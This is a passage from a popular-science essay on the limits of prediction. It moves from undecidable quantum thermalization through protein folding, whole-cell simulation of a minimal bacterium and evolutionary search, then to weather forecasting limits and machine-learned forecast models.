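The undecidable chains are also fragile. In the 2018 construction, special particles divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. Each segment lowers the energy slightly, by an amount that shrinks extremely fast with the segment's length. In the basic version, the reduction is at most 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of w particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia raise the energy of every dividing particle by a tiny amount ε. If ε is one millionth, this increase exceeds the reduction for every segment of five or more particles. For any positive ε, segments beyond a certain length no longer lower the energy, so an algorithm can settle whether there is a gap by checking the finite number of shorter lengths. An arbitrarily small change thus makes the question decidable for this family,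 though this does not show that every undecidable material is as fragile.

### Will an isolated system reach equilibrium?

An isolated quantum system usually settles into thermal equilibrium, much as a hot drink cools to room temperature, but some never do. Shiraishi and Matsumoto (2021), in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every chain of particles with identical interactions between neighbours, whether the chain will reach equilibrium, even when the starting state is fixed and simple. They estimate that about 120 possible states per particle are enough for this result to hold.

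In their construction, the computation happens as the system changes, rather than in a lowest-energy state. One machine decodes the input, which is stored in the proportion of 1s among certain particles. A second machine runs a program on that input. If the second machine halts, a third sweeps along the chain and switches many otherwise inactive particles from one state to another. Because these particles make up most of the chain, the long-run average of a measurable quantity shows whether the program halted.

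As with rule 110, we can still settle individual cases. Shiraishi and Matsumoto describe a system that reaches equilibrium if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is true. The hypothesis fits their construction because a machine can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove, without any simulation, that this system reaches equilibrium.

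### Finite samples and typical states

For any finite piece of material, a computer can in principle calculate its possible energies from a finite table of numbers. The table for a 10 by 10 grid of spins has 2^100 rows, so the calculation is decidable but infeasible. Gu and colleagues reply that infinite systems are still essential to physics, because ideas such as sharp phase transitions are exact only for infinite systems.

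Infinite models are useful because large samples behave almost like them. Suppose a material of the kind Cubitt and colleagues studied would acquire a gap only at a size larger than the Earth. Every laboratory sample would then behave as if it had no gap, and the infinite model would predict its behaviour badly. A physicist would need to predict the behaviour at the sample's actual size, which is computable.

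Computable questions can still be extremely hard. *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson, 2025) examines whether a measurable quantity in a finite chain settles, on average over unlimited time, at a given value. It proves that this question is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so even a quantum computer probably cannot answer it efficiently. Over a polynomial amount of time, a quantum computer can answer the question by simulating the system, but an ordinary computer could answer it efficiently only if it could efficiently simulate every quantum computer.

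Matsumoto (2025), in *More on Intractability of Thermalization*, reached similar conclusions about finite chains. For infinite chains, he proved that the question remains undecidable even when the interactions are fixed and all the particles except one start in the same state. That shared state contains the program's input.

Typical starting states are easier to predict than specially chosen ones. In *Quantum thermalization must occur in translation-invariant systems at high temperature*, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2025) proved that most states in a large collection of simple starting states reach equilibrium if the effective temperature is high enough, the interactions are the same everywhere, and no two different pairs of energy levels are separated by exactly the same amount. Physicists expect almost all interactions to meet the last condition. After a long time, measurements on any small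 region of such a system agree on average with the thermal prediction, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N particles. The theorem does not determine whether any particular starting state is an exception.

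## Proteins, cells and evolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Most random chains would not settle into a single shape. Evolution has selected chains that do, which makes their folding easier to predict than that of an arbitrary chain. In quantum chains, by contrast, specially chosen starting states can lead to behavior that is much harder to predict than that of typical ones.

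### Levinthal's count

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 amino acids, whose backbone has about 300 bonds that can rotate. If each bond has ten possible positions, the chain has 10^300 possible shapes. Proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that they can try at most about 10^8 shapes in that time.

Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, reach the same conclusion from a much more conservative count. If each of 100 amino acids has only two positions and the chain tries a new shape every 10^-12 seconds, trying all 2^100 shapes would take about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

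Levinthal concluded that proteins do not find their shape by random search. He thought that nearby amino acids quickly form local structures, which guide the folding of the rest of the chain. The chain could then settle into a stable shape even if another has lower energy. As evidence that the folding route matters, he described mutant bacteria whose enzyme refolded only below 37 °C but, once formed, survived up to 90 °C.

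### Hard chains and natural chains

Computer scientists study protein folding with a toy model, a chain of beads on a grid. Each bead is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. A fold scores one point for each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH scores nothing when it is straight and one point when it bends into a square.

In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every chain would solve every problem in NP quickly. Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for two dimensions. The H beads in their chains pack into a large square with some P beads caught inside, and the hard part is finding the alignment of these P beads that gives the best score.

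These theorems concern the hardest chains, and a real molecule that cannot find its lowest-energy shape will get stuck in another one. In 1994 Andrej Šali, Eugene Shakhnovich and Martin Karplus simulated 200 random chains of 27 beads on a cubic grid, and only 30 reliably found their lowest-energy shape. *Protein Structure Prediction* describes how the chain collapses quickly into a loose ball, searches slowly for one of the shapes that lead to the final one, and then folds fast. A chain of this length has about 10^16 shapes, but only about 10^10 are loose balls, and about a thousand shapes lead to the final one, so the search takes roughly ten million tries.

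In a chain with a random amino-acid sequence, a change that improves one contact often spoils another, so the chain can get stuck in many different shapes. In a natural protein, the contacts of the final shape mostly support one another, and the energy tends to fall as the chain approaches that shape. Physicists picture this as a funnel, and *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* attributes it to evolutionary selection of sequences. *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations* (2026) argues that selection for a protein's function, under thermal motion, can produce the funnel.

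Ivankov and Finkelstein object that a funnel alone does not explain the speed. A chain with a funnel could still have to give up nearly all its freedom of movement before it gained enough contacts to hold it together. Their own explanation is that a small folded core forms and grows. Each amino acid that joins the core loses freedom but gains contacts, and the two nearly cancel, except at the core's surface, where contacts are missing. The surface of a ball of L amino acids is proportional to L^(2/3), which gives a folding time of

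t ≈ τ × e^(c L^(2/3))

Here τ is about 10 nanoseconds, the time one amino acid takes to join the folded part, and c lies between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how tangled the shape is. For 100 amino acids, L^(2/3) is 21.5, so folding takes between half a millisecond and 12 days when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. A very stable protein in ordinary water folds faster, taking between about 10 microseconds and 7 seconds.

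By this formula, a tangled chain of several hundred amino acids would take far too long to fold as one unit, and biologists do not find such units in nature. Longer proteins fold in separate sections. The range of folding times is wide, but the average distance along the chain between touching amino acids narrows it. Across 107 proteins, the logarithm of this average has a correlation of 0.87 with the logarithm of the folding time. However, calculating the average requires knowing the protein's final shape.

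### Following the path or skipping it

Simulating every atom of a protein shows the path it takes as well as its final state. In 2010 the company D. E. Shaw Research used Anton, a computer it had built for such simulations, to simulate one millisecond of a 58-amino-acid protein's motion, which took about 400 billion time steps. The next year it simulated 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, most of them over hundreds of microseconds of motion. The proteins folded and unfolded more than 400 times in total, and most settled into structures within about two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured ones.

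These simulations remain among the longest of their kind, and they cover only fast-folding proteins. A protein that takes a second to fold would need a thousand times as many steps as the millisecond run. The formulas for the forces between atoms also introduce errors, and they reproduce folded shapes better than how a protein's stability changes with temperature.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how it folds. Its second version, which DeepMind presented in 2020, uses the protein's sequence and related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only with a matching mutation in the other, so the two positions change together across species. DeepMind trained a neural network on about 170,000 known structures to infer the shape from such patterns. In a blind test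 that year, half of its predictions placed the backbone within about one ångström of the measured structure. Each prediction took minutes or hours on a computer far less specialised than Anton.

This shortcut depends on a record left by evolution. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (2025) describes a related method, which infers contact energies from the sequences that evolution has kept, and calls it "a license to learn physics via bioinformatics". *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* discusses whether the success of such programs could hint that P equals NP, but suggests it is more likely that real folding is not NP-complete. AlphaFold's success gives no evidence about whether P equals NP, because it works on natural proteins and is not guaranteed to work on the chains in Crescenzi's proof.

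AlphaFold does not predict how long a protein takes to fold or which parts form first. It does not take temperature or acidity as input, so it returns the same shape for a protein in cold water and in boiling water. It also often predicts nearly the same structure for a mutant that falls apart as for the normal protein. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates many shapes of one protein in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and estimates stability to within about one kilocalorie per mole. But its samples have no order in time, so it does not predict rates either.

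A lack of data explains much of this gap. Ivankov and Finkelstein had folding times for 107 proteins, under a thousandth of the number of structures DeepMind used. They list learned predictors of folding time with correlations as high as 0.99, but with so few proteins and so many possible inputs, a high correlation may only reflect overfitting.

### A simulated bacterium

Cells contain thousands of kinds of molecule, and the most complete simulations use the simplest cell available, a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut its genes down to 493, few more than it needs to grow and divide. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated its whole life cycle in three dimensions in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026).

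ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes a simulation that combines several methods. Proteins move and react as individual particles on a grid with 10-nanometre spacing, as do RNA molecules, which carry copies of genes. The simulation models metabolism with equations for concentrations, and the chromosome as a chain of beads, each representing ten base pairs, the letters of DNA. The parts exchange results during the run, so if metabolism supplies fewer building blocks for DNA, for example, the chromosome copies itself more slowly.

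*QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports simulations of 50 bacterial cells. Each took four to six days on two graphics processors, 55 to 80 times as long as the real bacterium takes to grow and divide. Simulating a full cycle by following atoms, even in groups, would be infeasible. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a molecular model of the cell, at half its real diameter, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. Programs that simulate such models advance in steps of about 20 × 10^-15 seconds. A 105-minute cycle would therefore need 3 × 10^17 steps, which would take ten million years at a thousand steps a second.

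On average, the simulated cells divided within two minutes of the measured time of 105 minutes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The model also reproduced the measured lifetimes of RNA molecules, the numbers of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) and the spread of protein counts. Not all of these were independent predictions, because Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows and took the speed of DNA copying from a related bacterium.

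Some of the matches also need very little of the model. The sequencing data gave the ratio between copies of the place where DNA copying starts and copies of the place where it ends. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, report 1.28 for the model and about 1.2 for the real cells. In the model, copying starts at 5 minutes and ends at 50, so a cell has two copies of the start for 100 of its 105 minutes and two copies of the end for 55. Averaging over the cycle gives

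(5 × 1 + 100 × 2) / (50 × 1 + 55 × 2) = 205/160 = 1.28

This calculation counts cells of every age equally. In a growing culture, young cells outnumber old ones, and the standard formula that allows for this, 2^(45/105), gives 1.35. Both results depend only on the timing of DNA copying and cell division. The 45 minutes can also be calculated simply, since two DNA-copying machines, each handling 100 base pairs a second, have to copy 543,379 base pairs.

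### What the simulation gets wrong

The simulated cell could not separate its two chromosomes unaided, so Thornburg and colleagues added an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons to push them apart. Maytin and colleagues then looked for a natural mechanism. They studied SMC complexes, protein machines that attach to DNA and pull it into loops. Suppose that N of them work on a chromosome of L base pairs, each pulling in v base pairs a second for τ seconds before it falls off. The loop coverage

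N v τ / L

is then roughly the share of the chromosome in loops. They simulated 27 combinations of N, v and τ without the artificial force. In general, the chromosomes separated when the loop coverage was above 1.

Loop coverage predicts chromosome separation very well, but not perfectly. The chromosomes separated at a coverage of 0.92 (20 complexes, 500 base pairs a second, 50 seconds) but not at 1.29 (35 complexes, 200 base pairs a second, 100 seconds). In the terms we used for Markov chains, loop coverage is nearly closed, but the three numbers used to calculate it still add some information about the outcome.

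The simulated chromosome also shrank into a dense mass, while images of real cells show it spread through the whole interior. Maytin and colleagues kept it open by temporarily making its beads three times as wide. They suggest that the chromosome may have had too little time to relax, because they could simulate only microseconds of motion for every two seconds of the cell's life. Alternatively, the model may lack a force, such as the electrical repulsion between strands of DNA.

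The first would be a shortage of computing and the second a missing variable. Running the same model for longer could tell them apart. There is some evidence for a missing variable. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* starts from a model with only DNA and ribosomes, both uncharged, and traces the real cell's open layout to positively charged proteins.

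Other gaps have come from missing data. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of the cell's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that 30 essential genes had no known function when the team assembled a nearly complete network of the cell's metabolism, and that researchers later assigned functions to all 452 genes, partly from their sequences and predicted protein structures. A faster computer cannot simulate what a protein of unknown function does unless it can work out the function from the protein's atoms.

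### Predicting growth from a few numbers

Some predictions about cells need almost none of this detail. In 2010 Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues published laws that connect the growth rate of the bacterium *E. coli* to the share of its protein that is in ribosomes. Let λ be the growth rate and f the ribosomes' share. When the researchers changed the food, the measurements fell on a straight line:

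λ = a(f - f₀)

Ribosomes make all the protein, so more of them means faster growth, and f₀ is the share that does not contribute. When they slowed the ribosomes with an antibiotic instead, the cells made more ribosomes to compensate, and the measurements fell on another line:

λ = b(F - f)

Here F is the largest share that ribosomes can take. The number a measures how fast ribosomes work, and b how good the food is. Eliminating f from the two equations gives

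λ = (F - f₀) × ab/(a + b)

Scott and colleagues tested the theory by making cells produce a useless protein. If this protein takes up a share u of the total, less is left for ribosomes and everything else, and F falls to F - u. The ratio of the new growth rate to the old one is then 1 - u/(F - f₀), because a and b cancel. Earlier experiments had already put F - f₀ at about 0.48, so the theory predicts that a cell with 12% useless protein grows at three quarters of its normal speed, and one with 24% at half speed, on any food. Their measurements, and older ones by other groups, lay close to this line.

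The whole-cell model could in principle produce the same linear relationship by simulating thousands of reactions, but only for one species of bacterium, and each cell would take days to compute. The growth laws cannot predict whether the chromosomes will separate or what happens when a particular gene fails.

Boolean networks reduce each gene or protein to one of two states, on or off. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, proposed them in 1969 as a model of how genes control one another. A fixed rule sets the next state of each gene or protein from the states of those that act on it, as in a cellular automaton with irregular wiring. In 2004 Fangting Li and colleagues built a Boolean network of 11 proteins that control cell division in yeast. A protein switches on if more of the active proteins acting on it promote it than block it, switches off if more block it, and usually stays as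 it is if the numbers are equal.

The network has 2^11 = 2,048 states, few enough to check them all. Of these, 1,764 lead to a single resting state, which matches that of a yeast cell waiting to divide. When the signal to divide arrives, the network passes through the stages of division in the observed order and returns to rest. Li and colleagues built the network from interactions that biologists already knew, so comparing its order with the observed one tests that knowledge. The steps have no fixed duration, so the network cannot predict how long division takes.

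### Evolution as a search

The models above take the cell as given, but evolution changes which cells exist. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, Wolfram (2026) argues that natural selection alone does not explain why life has so many elaborate forms. In his view, simple rules very often produce irreducibly complex behaviour, and this is the "raw material" on which selection acts. Evolution then only needs to find and keep a piece of irreducible computation that happens to be useful, rather than design a complicated mechanism.

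He calls this approach a metamodel, meaning that it represents no particular organism. It grew out of a 2024 essay, *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, in which a cellular automaton's rule stands for the genes and the pattern it grows from a single cell stands for the organism. The longer the pattern lasts, the fitter the organism, but patterns that never die don't count. Two cell colours are too few, because a lone black cell then either vanishes at once or leaves a pattern that lasts forever. With three colours there are about 2.5 trillion rules.

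Suppose the colours are white, grey and black, and every entry in the rule table gives white, so the pattern dies after one row. If a mutation makes a lone black cell turn grey, the pattern lasts two rows, and selection keeps the change. If another then makes a lone grey cell turn black, the colours alternate forever, and selection rejects it. Wolfram made one random change at a time and kept any that did not shorten the pattern's life. Lifetimes stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. Different runs produced quite different long-lived patterns, many of which looked intricate and had no obvious plan. The 2026 essay reports that many other typical features of biology appear in such systems, and argues that "endless forms" are in some sense inevitable.

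The experiment shows that a blind search can find rules with complicated and useful behaviour, so such rules cannot be too rare or too isolated. It does not show that their behaviour is irreducible, which remains a conjecture for almost all automata, or that evolution favours irreducible parts. Proteins suggest that evolution often favours predictable ones. A chain that folded only after a long and delicate search would be useless to a cell, and the surviving chains fold quickly from almost any starting shape.

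### Can anyone list future functions?

Kauffman argues that evolution is "unprestatable", meaning that we cannot even list the possibilities in advance. By contrast, we can write down all the possible states of a chaotic or irreducible system, even though it is unpredictable. One of his examples is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps a fish at a constant depth, which evolved from lungs. Once it existed, a microbe could evolve to live in it, although selection had not shaped the bladder for that purpose. Kauffman thinks there is no definite list of the uses an organ could have, just as there is no complete list of the uses of a screwdriver. If a future use becomes a variable that affects selection, nobody can write down the equations in advance.

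Some new functions can be named before they evolve. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of *E. coli* in a liquid that contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food in the presence of oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, one population could. Biologists could have named this variable on the first day, but they could not have said when the ability would appear or in which population, because that depended on a sequence of chance mutations. When Lenski's group restarted the population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again, and more often from later samples, because earlier mutations had made it more likely.

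Palessandro tries to make Kauffman's claim exact by treating variables as ways to sort microstates. He asks separately whether we can list every variable that a description might need and whether we can tell which of them will ever matter. If there are finitely many microstates, both answers are yes. Four microstates can be sorted in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, so the list is long but finite. A finite deterministic system eventually repeats itself, so we can find out which variables matter by watching it until it does.

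With infinitely many microstates, no list covers every possible sorting. Most of those sortings have no physical meaning, so Palessandro does not rely on this point. He builds a system in which the list is easy to write. It has an endless row of hidden digits, each 0 or 1, and a display. The system occasionally copies a hidden digit to the display, and we must predict what the display shows. Digit 5 matters only if the system copies it at some time.

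In one version the system copies the digits in order, so every digit matters eventually, and we know when. In the other, it runs all possible computer programs, a step of each in turn, and copies digit n when program n halts. Digit n then matters if and only if program n halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every n. We know every variable that could matter and can compute the system's state at any given time, but we cannot tell, in general, which variables we will never need.

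The result gives a precise meaning to part of Kauffman's claim, but it does not establish the claim for life on Earth. The biosphere is finite, and Palessandro notes that a finite system can be unprestatable only in practice, because the search would take too long. Kauffman's supporters could also reply that the list contains the wrong things. One way of sorting the microstates of an ancient ocean separates those that contain a fish with a working swim bladder from those that do not. That sorting was on the list before there were fish, but nothing distinguished it from the astronomical number of sortings that never mattered to anything. More computing would have helped a biologist of that time find it only if she could say what she was looking for.

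## Weather forecasts and shortcuts learned from data

Weather forecasters know which variables people care about, such as wind, temperature and rain, whereas someone watching an ancient ocean could not have known which future functions to look for. Forecasters have always predicted these variables from other large-scale ones, because the atmosphere contains about 10^44 molecules, too many to track individually.

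### Boxes of air

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few averages for each one, including its wind, temperature and humidity. It then uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring boxes in each short time step. The boxes in the best global models are about 10 kilometres wide, according to Palmer's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). About five million columns of such boxes cover the Earth.

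These averages are not closed. Suppose two boxes both have an average relative humidity of 90%. In one, all the air is at 90% and there is no cloud. In the other, half the air is at 80% and half is at 100%, so half the box is cloudy and less sunlight reaches the ground. The weather in the two boxes will develop differently. Modellers therefore use formulas, called parameterizations, to estimate clouds and the airflow over small mountains from the averages. Since 1999 they have also added random numbers to some of these formulas, which correspond to the noise term in the Mori-Zwanzig formalism.

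With smaller boxes, a model relies less on the formulas but needs far more computation. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the physics-based model ICON takes steps of 144 seconds with boxes 80 kilometres wide and 4.5 seconds with boxes 2.5 kilometres wide. The finer version has 32 × 32 times as many columns and takes 32 times as many steps, so it needs about 33,000 times the computation.

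### Lorenz's finite horizon

For the planets, each tenfold improvement in the Earth's measured position adds the same 10 million years to the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts don't gain a fixed amount of time with each improvement. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system a thousand kilometres across double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small swirls of air, or eddies, inside a cloud double faster still. The small-scale errors also spread to larger scales, because a misplaced cloud slightly changes the winds around it, and those winds change the storm.

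Palmer illustrates the argument with a model whose forecasts are good for seven days, and whose only errors come from detail smaller than a box. If we halve the width of the boxes, the model can follow smaller motions, but errors in those motions might double in half the time. The forecast then gains only half of seven days. The next halving gains half as much again:

| Width of the boxes | Forecast horizon |
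|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days |
| 5 km | 10.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 12.3 days |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days |
| 10 m | 13.99 days |
| Halved without end | 14 days |

The factor of a half is only an example. In ordinary turbulence, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its width, so the time it takes to turn over is proportional to width^(2/3). Halving the width multiplies this time by 0.63, so the sum becomes 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + ..., which is still finite, about 2.7.

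If an eddy's speed were proportional to its width, all eddies would turn over in the same time. Each halving of the smallest eddy size measured would then add the same number of days to the forecast, without limit. Winds in the atmosphere roughly follow this pattern at scales above about 400 kilometres. Below that, they roughly follow a pattern in which smaller eddies turn over faster, so each halving adds less time. The limit on forecasts therefore comes from the smaller motions.

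Lorenz concluded that a small error makes a forecast worthless within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The equations are still deterministic, so an error of exactly zero would allow a forecast of any length. With the logistic map, by contrast, we can forecast as far ahead as we like by making the error small enough. Palmer calls Lorenz's result the real butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

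When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. In real air the halving would also have to stop, because viscosity smooths out eddies narrower than about a millimetre. Errors below that scale would again have a fixed Lyapunov time of roughly a second, so reducing them further would barely extend the forecast.

### Estimates of the limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, collect earlier estimates:

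| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Early global model in which errors doubled every five days (1966) | about 2 weeks |
| Middle latitudes, with today's starting errors cut tenfold (2019) | about 15 days |
| Models detailed enough to form storm clouds, middle latitudes | about 17 days |
| The same kind of model, tropics | more than 20 days |
| Averages of many forecasts (2015) | about 23 days |

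The estimates differ partly because researchers set different thresholds for calling a forecast useless. Selz and Craig put the horizon at the time when the spread between forecasts reaches a quarter of its final size. They ran groups of five ICON forecasts, with 20-kilometre grid boxes, from almost identical states. As they cut the starting differences from the size of today's errors to a tenth of that, the horizon lengthened steadily, as it does for the planets. Further cuts lengthened it less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

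In a simulation with 2.5-kilometre grid boxes, researchers cut the starting errors in the wind to a thousandth of those in today's forecasts. The energy of an error is proportional to its square, so this cut the energy to a millionth. Within 12 hours the energy had grown about a hundred thousandfold, mostly where it was raining, which brought it back to about a tenth of today's starting level.

Today's forecasts are too far from the limit for this growth to matter much. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that forecasts of smaller features often fail because of errors in the large-scale weather around them.

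### Forecasts learned from past weather

A machine-learned weather model forecasts the weather without solving the equations of fluid motion. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, and it makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input.

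*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based ones and, on common measures, give better forecasts for up to ten days. They are faster partly because they take longer time steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather can move the atmosphere forward a day in one step, while ICON, a physics-based model, needs 600 steps even with 80-kilometre grid boxes. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, but the trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

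A learned model still needs twice as many steps for a forecast twice as long, so it reduces computation by a constant factor, though a huge one. It is therefore not a shortcut by the growth-rate measure we used for cellular automata.

The US National Hurricane Center has used learned models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, published by eNCA, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The center ranks the model among its best tools.

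Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted that Isaias, the season's first Atlantic hurricane, would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore there, near Destin, in early October. One storm is little evidence, but the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that by the end of the 2025 season the model was already one of the best at predicting both the path and strength of storms. The meteorologist Michael Lowry calls it by far the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen.

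A storm's path depends mainly on winds hundreds of kilometres across, which a coarse description keeps. Its strength depends more on what happens near its centre.

### Why less detail can give better forecasts

Learned models may be accurate partly because their training data leave out some detail. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, using one of Lorenz's toy models of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale weather. They trained networks of identical design on versions of the data with different amounts of detail.

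A network that received only the slow variables, once every ten time steps, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of a network that received every variable at every step. The network with complete data reproduced the real system's rapid error growth, while errors in the slow-variable network grew about eight times more slowly. The slow-variable network had learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, but not how errors in the fast variables spread.

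Pangu-Weather has four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for 2.0 days. Small errors also grew faster in the one-hour network. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often and can add its own error each time.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Solving the physical equations backwards fails quickly because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing these processes magnifies every error. A network trained on real weather still usefully reconstructed the past for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts of the future. The networks had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere.

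### Hindcasts beyond two weeks

If learned models describe a system that is easier to predict than the atmosphere, using them to measure how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted is risky. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast for this. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error, and adjusted the starting state to reduce it. They repeated this many times. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and every case improved.

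For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim matched the weather over 32 days instead of 14. These runs stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. The runs are not forecasts, because the method requires the outcome in advance. But Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting state should lead to the right weather a month later if small-scale errors destroy all predictability within two weeks.

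The logistic map shows a weakness in this argument. Suppose we run it for 30 steps and record whether each value is above or below 1/2. Each of the 2^30 possible records has a starting value that produces it. We could toss a coin 30 times and then find a starting value that matches the tosses, but that would not make the coin predictable. Each extra toss would require about one more binary digit of the starting value. Vonich and Hakim also found that longer periods needed finer adjustments, and they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers to match 32 days.

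Weather is harder to match than coin tosses, because GraphCast's starting state contains only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce. A better test is whether the adjusted states also improve a different model's forecasts, as they should if they are closer to the real atmosphere. They reduced the four-day error by 21% in Pangu-Weather and by 62% in GraphCast. The adjustment therefore probably corrected the starting state in part, and in part made up for GraphCast's own faults. Some of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses.

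The main objection is that learned models lack the error growth that Lorenz's argument relies on. Selz and Craig started six of them from states that differed by a thousandth of today's starting errors. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, errors grew slowly from the start, and each cut in the starting error lengthened the forecast by the same amount, as it does for the planets. In GraphCast, errors grew quickly at first, but mostly because of numerical noise, which was weaker when the model ran on an ordinary processor. In two other models, the rapid growth disappeared on an ordinary processor. Errors did not grow mainly where it was raining in any of the six. Chen and colleagues found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

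Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. The evidence supports them, since errors in ICON grow faster as the grid boxes shrink, as we would expect if small motions cause the growth. Vonich and Hakim's alternative is that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Testing this would mean running their adjusted states in a physics-based model, which they suggest as future work.

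### Networks that predict cellular automata

It is hard to tell whether a network that forecasts the weather has found a shortcut or just learned an easier system. Cellular automata allow a clearer test.

Suppose a network has to predict a cell's colour 20 steps ahead. The colour depends on 41 starting cells, which have about 2.2 trillion possible patterns. For rule 90, a network could learn a shortcut. In binary, 20 is 10100, so only the four cells 12 and 20 places to either side matter, and the predicted cell is black exactly when an odd number of them are black. For rule 30, nobody knows a comparable regularity, and a network that predicted the colour directly might have to store much of a table with 2.2 trillion entries. A network that computed every intermediate row would need only the rule's eight entries, and a random row of a thousand cells contains each of them about 125 times.

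In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues propose more generally that for problems such as predicting automata or colliding bodies, networks have to perform more steps in sequence, not just more computation in parallel. A network with a fixed number of layers, a polynomial number of units and limited precision can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of levels can. Since rule 110 is P-complete, no such network can predict it for every starting row unless P equals NC. The limit does not apply to networks that write down intermediate results and read them back, as language models do when they reason step by step, because they can take more steps on longer problems.

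Liu and colleagues also write that predicting rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which does not rule out a parallel method that predicts t steps in, say, √t rounds. They acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give good enough approximate answers.

A network can also have enough layers and still not learn to compute the intermediate steps. In 2020 Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon trained small networks to predict the Game of Life, John Conway's two-dimensional automaton, n steps ahead. A network with 2n + 1 layers can do this exactly, but networks of that minimal size rarely learned to, and only much larger ones did so consistently. Changing the sign of one initial weight could make a small network fail to learn the task.

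Predicting intermediate steps helps networks forecast automata, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less accurate when it took shorter steps. One reason is that a network predicting an automaton can round every cell to black or white after each step, which removes small errors before they spread. Weather variables are continuous, so a weather model can't remove errors this way and carries them into the next step.

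### Typical cases and hardest cases

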